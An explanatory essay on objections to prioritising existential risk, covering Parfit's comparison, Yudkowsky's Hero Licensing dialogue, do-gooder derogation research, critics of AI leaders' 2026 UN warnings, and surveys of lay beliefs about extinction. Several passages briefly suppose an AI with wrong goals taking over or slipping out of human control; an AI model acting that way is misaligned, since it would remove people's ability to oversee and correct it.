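# Is it naive to prioritise existential risk? The objection and the replies to it

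## The claim and the three charges against it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The most commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Over the past few decades a number of philosophers, followed by some charities and careers advisers, have argued that reducing these risks deserves far more effort than it gets, and a few have put it ahead of every other cause. People who take up that view are often told that it is arrogant or naive to try to save the world, and that they would do more good as a teacher, a doctor or a good neighbour.

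Nate Soares heard a similar objection at about fourteen, when he had just learned in school how the government of the United States works, thought it a mess, and resolved to fix it. In his essay *On saving the world*, he recalls that adults smiled and praised his critical thinking. A few of them took the time to explain that he would one day see that the best way to change the world is to settle down and teach, or run a church, or just be kind to people. Soares later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, but he had not yet considered existential risk when he got this advice, and he dates his agreement with MIRI to July 2013. The adults were therefore responding to a boy with a very large aim, not expressing doubts about human extinction.

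In *You can't save the world*, a column for the *Korea Times*, Lartigue (2014) recalls giving similar advice to a high-school student in Seoul who asked him how to save the world. He answered that the world does not want to be saved, that the student would probably get shot trying, and that it would be more practical to help even one person in the neighbourhood or at school. These are three separate charges, and rebutting one does not answer the other two.

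### Some terms, and Parfit's comparison

Most writers take their definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as a risk of either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts the outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, include a future in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over but keeps some humans alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

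Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says it is not completely clear what the concept means and asks, among other things, whether it should be defined by lost potential or lost expected value. For example, a tyranny that people could in principle overthrow, but almost certainly never would, leaves the potential intact but destroys most of the expected value.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. A person's marginal contribution is the difference they make compared with what would have happened anyway. A surgeon who takes a post that an equally good surgeon would have filled may operate on hundreds of patients and still contribute little at the margin. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours,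 was probably reasoning this way when he said in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* that being a doctor has a smaller impact than one might think.

The case for putting existential risk first often starts from a comparison on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit describes three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is larger. He thinks most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. That is also the larger difference in the number of deaths. With a population of eight billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more.

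Parfit holds that the remaining step is much larger. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still lie ahead. If that possible history were a day, he says, only a fraction of a second would have passed (about 0.4 seconds, if civilisation is five thousand years old). He expects two groups that agree on little else to share his view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future happiness. The other group cares little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the best of these to come in later centuries.

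The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If they never do, the 99 per cent war is itself an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between it and a war that kills everyone disappears. A reader can also reject the utilitarian half of the argument by taking a person-affecting view, on which it is no loss when a possible person never comes to exist. And Parfit only ranks the outcomes, which doesn't settle how likely the war is, whether anyone can prevent it, or who should try.

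### Four claims that sound like one

Between Parfit's ranking and a young person's choice of career lie several claims, and people on both sides run them together:

1. Reducing existential risk is a priority for society, among others.
2. It is society's top priority.
3. It should be the priority of this particular person.
4. This person will succeed.

Even critics may accept that reducing existential risk is one priority among others. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues against the thesis that the best available ways of reducing it have astronomical value, but allows that they may be valuable.

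"Top priority" is a much bigger claim, and it is easy to make it without noticing. Bostrom titled a 2011 version of a paper *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, but for the 2013 journal article he chose the milder phrase "global priority". Ord calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time". Bostrom's strongest phrase, quoted by MacAskill and Assadi, is that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but he addressed it to utilitarians who add up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live and who treat a gamble as worth exactly its expected value. He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* complains that critics treat it as a stronger principle,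 one that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt.

One can care a great deal about the distant future and still deny that existential risk comes first. MacAskill and Assadi reject the top-priority claim although they write for longtermists, people who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that chance but make the whole of the future 5 per cent worse. The expected value is therefore 99 per cent of a full future without the government and 95 per cent with it. Under Maxipok, we should still choose the government. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that reducing existential risk remains important but that shaping the values and institutions of the future can rival it in importance.

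Not everyone in a society would have to work on its top priority, either. A country that puts winning a war above everything else still needs bakers. What a particular person should do depends on how much difference their own work would make, which depends on their abilities and on how many others are already working on the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd says that the organisation wants people to concentrate on the existential risks that are biggest, most neglected and most solvable. He also worries about how much attention its lists draw to a few career paths, given that personal fit matters too.

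Objectors most often attack the claim that this person will succeed, but these defenders do not make that claim. Todd told Qureshi (2026) that "we can't guarantee this will go well", but that people can do a lot at the margin to make a good outcome more likely. Soares writes that when he made his resolution as a teenager, he "didn't believe" he was going to save the world; he "just decided to". He argues that if one person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, there had better be a million people trying. Taken literally, a million independent chances give about a 63 per cent probability that at least one person succeeds, though each person should still expect to fail. A keener advocate may promise more than these prominent and fairly careful writers do, and the verb "save" does not help, because it implies success.

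### Arrogance, naivety and misplaced priority

The objection also contains three separate charges. The charge of arrogance is that the speaker is not fit for the task. The charge of naivety is that the risk is unreal or that nobody can change it. The charge of misplaced priority is that people nearby, or people alive now, have the stronger claim.

Changing the speaker or the cause can show which of these charges an objector has in mind. If the objector would not complain about a leading virologist who announced that she would spend her career on engineered pandemics, the complaint against the student was about fitness. If the objector is more receptive to a student who wants to end malaria than to one who wants to prevent extinction, the objector is responding to something besides the size of the ambition.

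Someone can make the arrogance charge without disputing the risk itself. The charge succeeds if the speaker overrates his or her abilities and the mistake either wastes years that would have done good elsewhere or leads to harm. The natural evidence is the record of similar people, and here defenders concede a good deal. *How to Save the World*, a post that urges readers to try, admits that the track record of people who set out to solve the world's biggest problems for good "isn't that spectacular". A reader who commented on Soares's essay remembered thinking, as a child, that communism ought to work. The commenter would have bet years on it, was probably no cleverer than the people who did, and so preferred small things, partly for fear of doing something awful that got many people killed.

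Soares's own story gives the charge some support. He calls his younger self arrogant. He says he repeatedly judged a design for society perfect and later found a fatal flaw in it. He also says that for nearly a decade he never asked whether designing social systems was the best way to improve the world.

That is only one case, though, and the poor general record belongs to people who set out to solve a problem outright. It is much less relevant to someone who keeps the accounts at a biosecurity charity. Todd told Qureshi that many of the organisations 80,000 Hours surveys want people for management, hiring and accounting. An accountant who takes such a job makes no grand claim about herself, however large her employer's aim. To judge whether the charge applies to a particular person, we would need to know how people of similar ability have done in that role and what competent judges think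 of the person's work so far. Some of the charge's force may instead come from ideas about status and who is allowed to try, which evidence of competence would not address.

The charge of naivety is about facts in the world. One form of it is that the risk is unreal or too small to bother with. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, offers two grounds for this: the base rate of human extinction is zero, and forecasts beyond about five years are almost useless for policy because their accuracy is so hard to estimate. The base rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the post partly concedes. We can learn a good deal about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes from some 300,000 years of human survival, but very little about the risk from weapons invented within living memory.

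The point about forecasts is more serious. Thorstad lists several estimates: Ord's one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent for a collapse of civilisation by 2100, and a median of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. These are judgements about different events, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. Without such a record, a confident estimate of "practically zero" doesn't have much support either.

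This form of the charge succeeds only if the risk is negligible by every route, because evidence against one scenario lowers the total risk only by that scenario's share. Objectors often consider only one route. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would slip out of control, when such systems could also make it easier for humans to build dangerous technologies.

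In the other form of the naivety charge, critics accept that the risk is real but deny that anyone can reduce it. This is hard to test directly, because a century without catastrophe would look the same whether prevention had worked or had been unnecessary. The available evidence is about intermediate steps, such as whether a survey finds the asteroids it looks for, whether a treaty leads governments to dismantle warheads, or whether a laboratory rule prevents leaks. Such work does not require detailed predictions of the distant future, since a pandemic, for example, could come within ten years. But a government may be able to reduce a risk that one more volunteer cannot, so even if the charge is wrong about society, it may be right about an individual.

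Someone who makes the charge of misplaced priority can accept that the risk is real and the speaker is competent. The charge succeeds if we owe more to some people than to others, and if the difference is large enough to outweigh what is at stake in a catastrophe. One could argue that neighbours and fellow citizens have a special claim on us, that merely possible people have no claim, or that benefits count for less the later they come. The last argument is the hardest to defend. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a single death today counts for more than 10<sup>43</sup> deaths ten thousand years from now, and most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

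Preferring to help people alive now is not enough reason to dismiss existential risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills all eight billion of them amounts to eight million expected deaths. Whether money or effort would save more of them if it went to reducing existential risk or to, say, malaria control is an empirical question about cost and how much additional work would achieve. We have to assess a preference for one's own neighbourhood mostly by moral argument instead, checking whether the principle behind it is consistent with other judgements we are unwilling to give up.

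Parfit offers one such argument in the chapter that contains his three outcomes. Under common-sense morality, parents should give some priority to their own children. Parfit argues that in some cases, if all parents did so, all their children would be worse off than if none did. Protection from a global catastrophe may well be such a case, because each family gains very little from its own efforts but every family gains from the efforts of all. The argument supports a shared duty to contribute, for instance through taxes or public policy, but it does not show that Lartigue's student should give up helping a classmate and make existential risk a life's work.

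## Why the aim sounds arrogant

People often call the aim of saving the world arrogant before they know much about the person who holds it. This is odd if they mean that the person is unfit for the task, because they have little evidence of that person's ability. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, argues that they are objecting to a claim of high rank. Another possible explanation, from some psychologists, is that people put down others whose moral choices make them feel judged. There are also good reasons for the reaction, since most people who say they can save the world are wrong and nobody has time to hear them all out.

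### The hero licence

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the institute that Soares later led. *Hero Licensing* is an imaginary conversation that he wrote mostly in 2014. It is set in a park in 2010, where Eliezer, the author's younger self, is writing a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that he hopes will give readers a feel for reasoning well. A passer-by named Pat Modesto asks him about it. A masked stranger, fairly obviously the author from 2014, then tells them that the story will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on fanfiction.net and collect at least 15 million page views. Eliezer puts the chance of success on that scale at about 10 per cent, while Pat thinks 0.1 per cent would be extremely generous.

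Pat is taking what forecasters call the outside view. He estimates Eliezer's chances from how often similar attempts succeed and sets aside the details of this one. He dismisses nine-tenths of the 500,000 stories as rubbish and nine-tenths of the remainder as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. He grants that Eliezer is in the top tenth of those, making him one of 500. He then doubles the odds against him to allow for other sites with fewer but better stories.

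Pat then asks whether Eliezer has written any Harry Potter fan fiction before, whether he can name a single award in the field, and whether he has shown his plan to any of its leading authors. The answer is no each time, and the stranger adds that Eliezer has not even read books four to six of the original series. Eliezer calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He has said he will attempt something above his current standing, and Pat wants proof that he is already qualified to try.

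Eliezer assumes that people resent anyone who claims a hero's rewards in advance, but won't mind an attempt if he admits he has achieved nothing yet. The stranger tells him he has misread how most people feel about status. He says that a real chance of doing something important already carries some status, and that people feel you need a certain rank before you may reach for the next one up. If Eliezer's rank is too low, he can't admit to a 10 per cent chance without overreaching. He can't quietly make the attempt either, because trying implies that he thinks the chance is more than tiny. Promising to work hard doesn't help, since anyone could promise that.

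So far the listener has only a feeling about the person, and still needs a reason to think the person will fail. Yudkowsky thinks listeners work backwards to find one. If someone of low rank could spot an important job that nobody was doing, that person might have a chance of doing it. To rule this out, the listener supposes that capable people have already found and handled everything that matters. The stranger calls a planet where this is true the Adequate World. Its experts still make mistakes, but an outsider can't tell which of their views are mistaken, much as an ordinary investor can't tell whether Microsoft's shares are overpriced or underpriced.

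There is good reason to think so with shares, because traders who notice a mispriced share can make money by correcting it. An economist who hears of a simple rule for doubling one's money every year is therefore right to look for the catch. The stranger asks which grant-maker is paid less when an important problem goes unfunded. If none is, research funding lacks the incentive that makes share prices hard to beat, and an outsider could be right that an important problem is being neglected. But Yudkowsky allows that the same bad incentives could also defeat anyone who tries to work on the problem.

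### Maude's three positions

Pat himself does not apply this reasoning to saving the world. He thinks Eliezer is less likely to write the most popular Harry Potter story than to make a useful contribution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems smarter than people to pursue the goals their makers intend. He says thousands of authors are competing over Harry Potter, while almost nobody is working on alignment. Maude Stevens, a bystander who introduces herself as the true voice of modesty and the outside view, finds this ridiculous. She and Pat appeal to the same method but get opposite answers. The stranger explains that Pat knows the status hierarchy among fan-fiction authors but has no sense that alignment is a grand thing to attempt, while the reverse is true of Maude.

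Maude first argues that the field already covers the problem. Machine ethicists study trolley dilemmas, economists study technological unemployment, and computer scientists study agents that obey rules like Asimov's laws of robotics. Anyone in machine learning might also contribute. Eliezer replies that none of this helps with the technical problems he has in mind, such as specifying goals that still produce good outcomes when the system is smarter than its makers, or keeping those goals stable while the system modifies itself.

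Maude then argues that if the problem were as important as Eliezer claims, he would not be one of the only people working on it. Pat suggests that grants for such work may simply be hard to get. Maude replies that they are hard to get because grant-makers have made an informed decision that it is a pseudo-problem. Eliezer points out that he is not defying a consensus, since the most commonly used undergraduate textbook on AI discusses the issue, and researchers at all levels of seniority talk about it freely and disagree about how large the risk is.

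So Maude proposes that the grant-makers did look into it, and decided to advance AI in other ways until it reaches some threshold, then launch a large joint effort on alignment. Eliezer asks to see the papers where they worked this out. For Maude to be right, a hundred organisations would have had to reach the same conclusion without leaving any record of their reasoning. The stranger expects her to say next that the problem is easy, or that human-level AI is centuries away.

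Any of Maude's positions could be correct about a particular risk. Astronomers, for example, are already looking for dangerous asteroids. Moving from one argument to another doesn't prove bad faith, since people who hold a view for good reasons often defend it badly. We should worry, though, that Maude wouldn't change her mind however many or few people were working on a problem. She takes a busy field as evidence that the problem is in good hands, but when she has to admit that the field is nearly empty, she concludes that there is no problem.

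But Yudkowsky wrote her lines, and he has spent his career on a problem that many experts thought unimportant. He would naturally prefer to believe that his critics were defending a hierarchy. He also wrote most of the dialogue after the novel had succeeded, so he gave his younger self the 10 per cent estimate when he already knew the outcome. The stranger concedes that Eliezer would worry about hindsight. We would also need to hear from writers who gave themselves a one in ten chance and failed.

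### What the outside view can settle

Eliezer complains that a critic can use the outside view against any project by choosing comparisons that predict failure. Somebody who works on existential risk belongs among people who have announced that they would save the world, whose record is dismal, but also among researchers who entered a small field early, who have probably done better. The stranger also notices that Pat gives better odds to more respected writers. Pat would give a well-known fan author called Nonjon one chance in ten and the novelist Neil Gaiman two in three. This is weaker evidence of snobbery than it seems, because a forecaster who ignored status would also favour writers who had already written successful stories.

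Rejecting comparison groups can also be abused. Eliezer says that he is "already walking outside" whatever comparison group Pat puts him in, which is what a crank would say. He adds that this doesn't mean he will succeed, only that he draws no conclusion about himself from the group. Pat objects that if Eliezer has good reasons for his 10 per cent, he should be able to explain them, and that inventors of bad physics theories also believe they have reasons they can't communicate. Eliezer can only answer that he knows the book he is trying to write.

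Pat tries a second method. Eliezer names the things that have to go well, and Pat assigns them probabilities: 80 per cent that he keeps his enthusiasm, 50 that he writes fast enough, 25 that the story comes out as good as he imagines, and 50 that he learns quickly enough. The product is 5 per cent, half of Eliezer's 10 per cent, before Pat considers the audience. Eliezer objects that the factors depend on one another, since an enthusiastic author writes faster. They also don't all have to go right, because he could win a large audience, then slow down, and still have a large effect. Anyone who keeps adding steps to such a list will eventually get a number close to zero. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that 10 per cent was right.

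One reader of the dialogue commented that Pat ignores a more useful piece of evidence, which is that Eliezer has already started writing and thinks it is going well. The commenter would be sceptical of a physicist friend who said he could probably solve a famous problem if he tried, but would take him much more seriously if he had a solution in mind, had been working out the details and gave himself a one in ten chance. Another reader replied that Pat can't see any of this from outside and that anyone could say it. But Pat could check how the writing is going by asking to read a chapter.

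Eliezer also refuses one defence that Pat offers him, that the project is so important that a one-in-a-million chance would justify it. He says, "If I ever say that you can just shoot me." Soares, by contrast, was willing to argue from such a chance. Without that defence, Eliezer's case against Pat depends on his really having fairly good odds.

### Feeling judged

One commenter doubted that people have an innate sense of status and asked what experiment would reveal it. Psychologists have tested a related reaction. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin asked why meat-eaters are often rude about vegetarians, who do them no harm. They hypothesised that a person who acts on moral grounds implicitly criticises everyone who acts differently, and that people who expect this criticism defend themselves by putting the critic down.

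In the first study, 52 undergraduates at a private university filled in a one-page survey. Minson and Monin left out the five vegetarians. The other 47 rated the morality of various people on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), and guessed how vegetarians would rate them. Then they wrote three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians.

Forty-seven per cent of the students volunteered at least one negative word about vegetarians. Most of these words were about character, such as "self-righteous", "annoying" and "preachy", and hardly any were about looking thin or pale. On average, the students rated vegetarians as more moral than non-vegetarians, at 0.53 against 0.21. But they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points, roughly nine times as large. The more morally superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's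 words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

A correlation doesn't establish which attitude causes the other, since people who already dislike vegetarians may imagine them as smug for that reason. So in the second study, Minson and Monin randomised the order of the questions for 255 non-vegetarian undergraduates. Some students said how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on ten traits, such as kind or mean and stupid or intelligent. The others rated vegetarians first. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse, the students who had just imagined being judged gave vegetarians an average of 3.79, compared with 3.62 from the others.

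The difference is statistically significant (p < .02) but small, about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages are slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. Two of the ten traits were "judgmental" and "conceited", and a student who has just pictured vegetarians condemning meat-eaters might mark them down on those without feeling any resentment. So the experiment shows that the thought of being judged lowers people's ratings somewhat, but it is less clear that wounded pride is the reason.

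Minson and Monin also describe earlier, more directly relevant experiments by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008). Participants looked at a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only African American, then evaluated someone who had refused to pick a suspect and called the task offensive. People who had only watched preferred this rebel to someone who had gone along with the task, but people who had already accused the black suspect disliked the rebel. Those who disliked the rebel more also tended to expect the rebel to dislike them, and the dislike was weaker when participants first had a chance to affirm their own worth. The rebel behaved the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from what the participants had done.

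None of these experiments tested reactions to people who work on existential risk, or to large ambitions of any kind. A vegetarian doesn't claim to be able to save anything. But people who work on existential risk may well imply a similar criticism of others. Someone who says that preventing extinction matters more than any other cause implies, intentionally or not, that a children's nurse has devoted her life to something less important. A teacher who tells a pupil that teaching is the best way to change the world may be defending her own choice, but she may equally be passing on what she has learned in thirty years of teaching.

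The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Collusion Toward Moral Mediocrity*, compares morality to a class graded on a curve. If everyone does badly, the teacher still has to give some good marks, so the pupils resent anyone who studies hard. He thinks most people aim to be about as good as those around them. When a friend stops flying for the sake of the climate or gives away 15 per cent of her income, they have to make a similar sacrifice or fall behind, and it is much easier to find fault with her.

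Schwitzgebel predicts from this that people will put down their peers, but not anyone they already regard as a moral hero or who lives a very different life. He also predicts that they will do it only where they could be expected to make a parallel sacrifice themselves. He reports no test of either prediction. If he is right, though, feeling judged is a poor explanation of the two pieces of advice that Soares and Lartigue recall, because in both cases adults were speaking to a teenager. Feeling judged would better explain the reaction of a fellow student who is choosing between a consulting job and a biosecurity charity.

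In other cases, too, one explanation can apply without the other. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to pandemic preparedness and claims no special talent isn't claiming a higher status, but her colleagues may still feel judged. People may tell a young chemist to know his place when he says he intends to win a Nobel prize, even though he makes no moral demand on anyone. One could find out which explanation fits a given listener by asking how they react to each of these people.

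### The reaction as a filter

Suppose instead that the listener is simply short of time. In an invented example, a thousand people each claim to have found a way to save the world, and five of the claims are sound, meaning they deserve serious work. A quick look at each person's credentials lets through 80 per cent of the sound claims and 5 per cent of the unsound ones.

| | Pass the check | Fail the check | Total |
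|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsound | 50 | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

A claim that passes is sound about 7 per cent of the time (4 in 54). That is poor, but it is fifteen times better than picking a claim at random, and the listener has only 54 claims to read instead of a thousand. The test also rejects one sound claim in five. On these numbers, Pat's questions about awards and earlier work are sensible, and he can ask them without caring about anybody's status.

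The result depends on how well credentials indicate whether a claim is sound. In a new field, where no one has had time to earn credentials, the check might reject four in five sound claims while letting through as many unsound ones as before. A claim that passes would then be sound only 2 per cent of the time. Eliezer similarly says that telling people to respect academics is bad general advice, because it treats economics, where he thinks scholarly standards are fairly high, like nutrition science, where he thinks they are low.

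A listener can also read a few pages of each of the 54 claims that passed the credentials check. If this second check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, about six claims survive. More than half of those are sound, but he has now lost nearly two of the original five sound claims. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how much a missed claim matters. If the sound claims are about preventing extinction, missing two could matter far more than wasting a few weeks on cranks. If people could do harm by acting on the unsound ones, a stricter check looks better. The best guide to whether they would do harm is what would-be world-savers have actually done.

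One commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue tried to work out what Pat and Maude might be right to protect. The commenter suggested that Pat wants attention to go to authors who have already written something good. A person who only describes a future masterpiece can always make it sound better than a real book, and at a party he may get the credit that those authors earned. The commenter defended Maude by recalling a meetup where a scientist listed the failings of science in front of a believer in psychic energy. The commenter feared that many people can only trust or distrust science as a whole, in which case it is better that they trust it.

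Both of these are reasons to discourage big claims as well as to ignore them. But scorn probably discourages the wrong people, because a careful person may never speak, while a crank who is sure he is right will put up with a lot of ridicule. Another commenter felt "not allowed" for years to estimate how likely their own ideas were to succeed, and when they finally did, they decided that shelving the ideas had been a mistake. The table can't include such losses, because those claims never reach the listener.

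What the speaker is asking for also matters. Another commenter said that a failed attempt takes nothing from anyone, as long as the person hasn't conned people out of resources. Someone replied that investors and philanthropists do have to ask why they should believe in a project. The filter helps a donor or a busy reader choose which claims to look at. A student who only wants to spend his own evenings learning about pandemics doesn't need anyone's permission, and a low base rate is at most a reason for him to check his progress early.

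### Eminent speakers

If the complaint is that the speaker lacks standing, it ought to fade when the speaker has a great deal of it. A UN Security Council briefing on 23 September 2026 was a chance to test this. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the Council. With them were Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly set up.

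Only some of the speakers made a claim like the one that gets a student laughed at. Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", but he also warned against "doomerism" and said OpenAI would seek a middle path. Delangue used his time to argue for open-source AI.

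Critics that autumn treated junior and senior speakers differently. Earlier in September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after four months and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, opened with Coxon's age and his four months in the job, and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. A columnist in Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) called Coxon's post "a breakdown". The same columnist objected that Altman's background is in investments and sales, and asked why anyone would trust him to be candid about what AI can do.

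Other critics questioned the motives of those raising the alarm. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most leading AI systems need. The title of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes what Huang said a few days before the briefing about the AI leaders who were raising the alarm. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, Huang suggests that companies asking for a slowdown really want relief from existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, criticises both self-interest and misplaced priorities, arguing that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

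After the briefing, Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a company hoping to sell the most powerful technology in history gains from the idea that the technology could end the world. He allowed that the danger might be real and that the warnings could be both alarm and advertising.

Critics were already making the charge of self-interest before the briefing, so the briefing did not turn their charge from "crank" to "self-interested". In April, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* described fear as the industry's ultimate sales pitch. In July, John Thickstun of Cornell University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, said that OpenAI had been running the same publicity campaign since 2019. Critics also still doubted the competence of eminent people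 in the field. The Wonkette columnist was not sure that a single AI chief executive or researcher understood the product. Serazio treated Coxon's warning, too, as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

The emphasis moves from fitness towards motive as the speaker gains standing. All the explanations above predict that the complaint about fitness will weaken, because an eminent speaker holds the hero licence, may no longer count as a peer, and passes the credentials check. A reader who suspects that the complaint was only ever about status will say, as Maude does, that critics found a new excuse when the old one failed. But company heads, unlike students, have money at stake, and a sensible listener would ask about that even with no doubts about their competence. The critics were also different people, so we can't tell whether any one of them switched.

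In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the self-interest explanation is plainly false. He points to the 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. This is good evidence that the profit motive did not create the belief, but weaker evidence about why a company publicises it now, and Serazio's argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere. There is also money at stake in playing down the danger, since a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales.

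Bengio is the better test of the objection, because he is as eminent as anyone in the field and does not run an AI company. He told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he also urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race was "the product of choices". A critic who rejects his warning can't attribute it to a lack of credentials or a product to sell, and so has to argue that he is wrong about the risk.

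## Whether people dismiss it because they doubt the risk

Someone who dismisses Bengio's warning may think that humanity is in no danger. That would be the most straightforward reason for calling someone naive for trying to save the world, and the right reply would be evidence about the risk. But when researchers ask the public, most people say that there is a real chance of extinction within a century, that it would be bad, and that people could do something to prevent it. They still tend to rank prevention behind healthcare and homelessness.

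Much of the evidence comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The researchers recruited participants through online survey panels between July 2022 and March 2024, so these are not random samples of either country's population.

### What people already accept

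In the first study, 185 Americans gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. In China, 143 people gave a median of 15 per cent for this century, though the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. A second American sample, of 251 people in 2024, also gave a median of 5 per cent. Both American medians are close to the 6 per cent median from an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk.

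The exact numbers don't deserve much trust. The average in the first American sample was 20 per cent, four times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3.1 per cent of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. By contrast, *End of world beliefs are common*, by Billet and colleagues, reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime, though this includes people who expect God to end it. Still, about three-quarters of the participants in each of Coleman's three surveys put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or more, which suggests that most of them don't consider the idea fantasy.

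About two-thirds of each sample said extinction would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Among the 185 Americans, 92.4 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before reducing the risk became the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Most participants (71.4 per cent of the Americans and 64.3 per cent of the Chinese) set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk. Even the American median is very high, since a 30 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

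Yet 62.7 per cent of the same Americans agreed with a statement, presented on its own, that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. The two majorities overlap, so at least a third of the sample must have called preventing extinction the top priority while also implying that extinction was too unlikely to be one. The statement was easy to agree with because it mentioned no competing use for the money.

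The 251 Americans in the later study had to choose. They ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8 (least important), with these average results:

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
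| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

People disagreed a good deal about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, the largest of the eight. If everyone had ranked it at random, the figure would have been about 2.3. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top or near the bottom, with relatively few in the middle. Someone who says extinction comes first may be talking to a person who agrees or to one who ranks it below transport.

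How people rank extinction risk also depends on how the question is asked. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether funding work against extinction was more or less important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.43, above the midpoint of 4 and in favour of the work against extinction. But the survey was largely about extinction, and participants compared this work with the other areas as a group, so they didn't have to rank it against health care alone.

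The same gap between belief and priority appears in newer polling on AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. These voters were not dismissing the risk as unreal, though "don't care" is too strong, since a voter limited to two issues may care about AI and still name the cost of living and healthcare.

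### Who could do anything about it

Coleman and colleagues also asked the 251 Americans how much various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). Governments scored highest, at 5.78, followed by companies at 4.87. Social movements, non-profit organisations and influential individuals all scored between 3.8 and 4. Typical citizens scored lowest, at 3.04.

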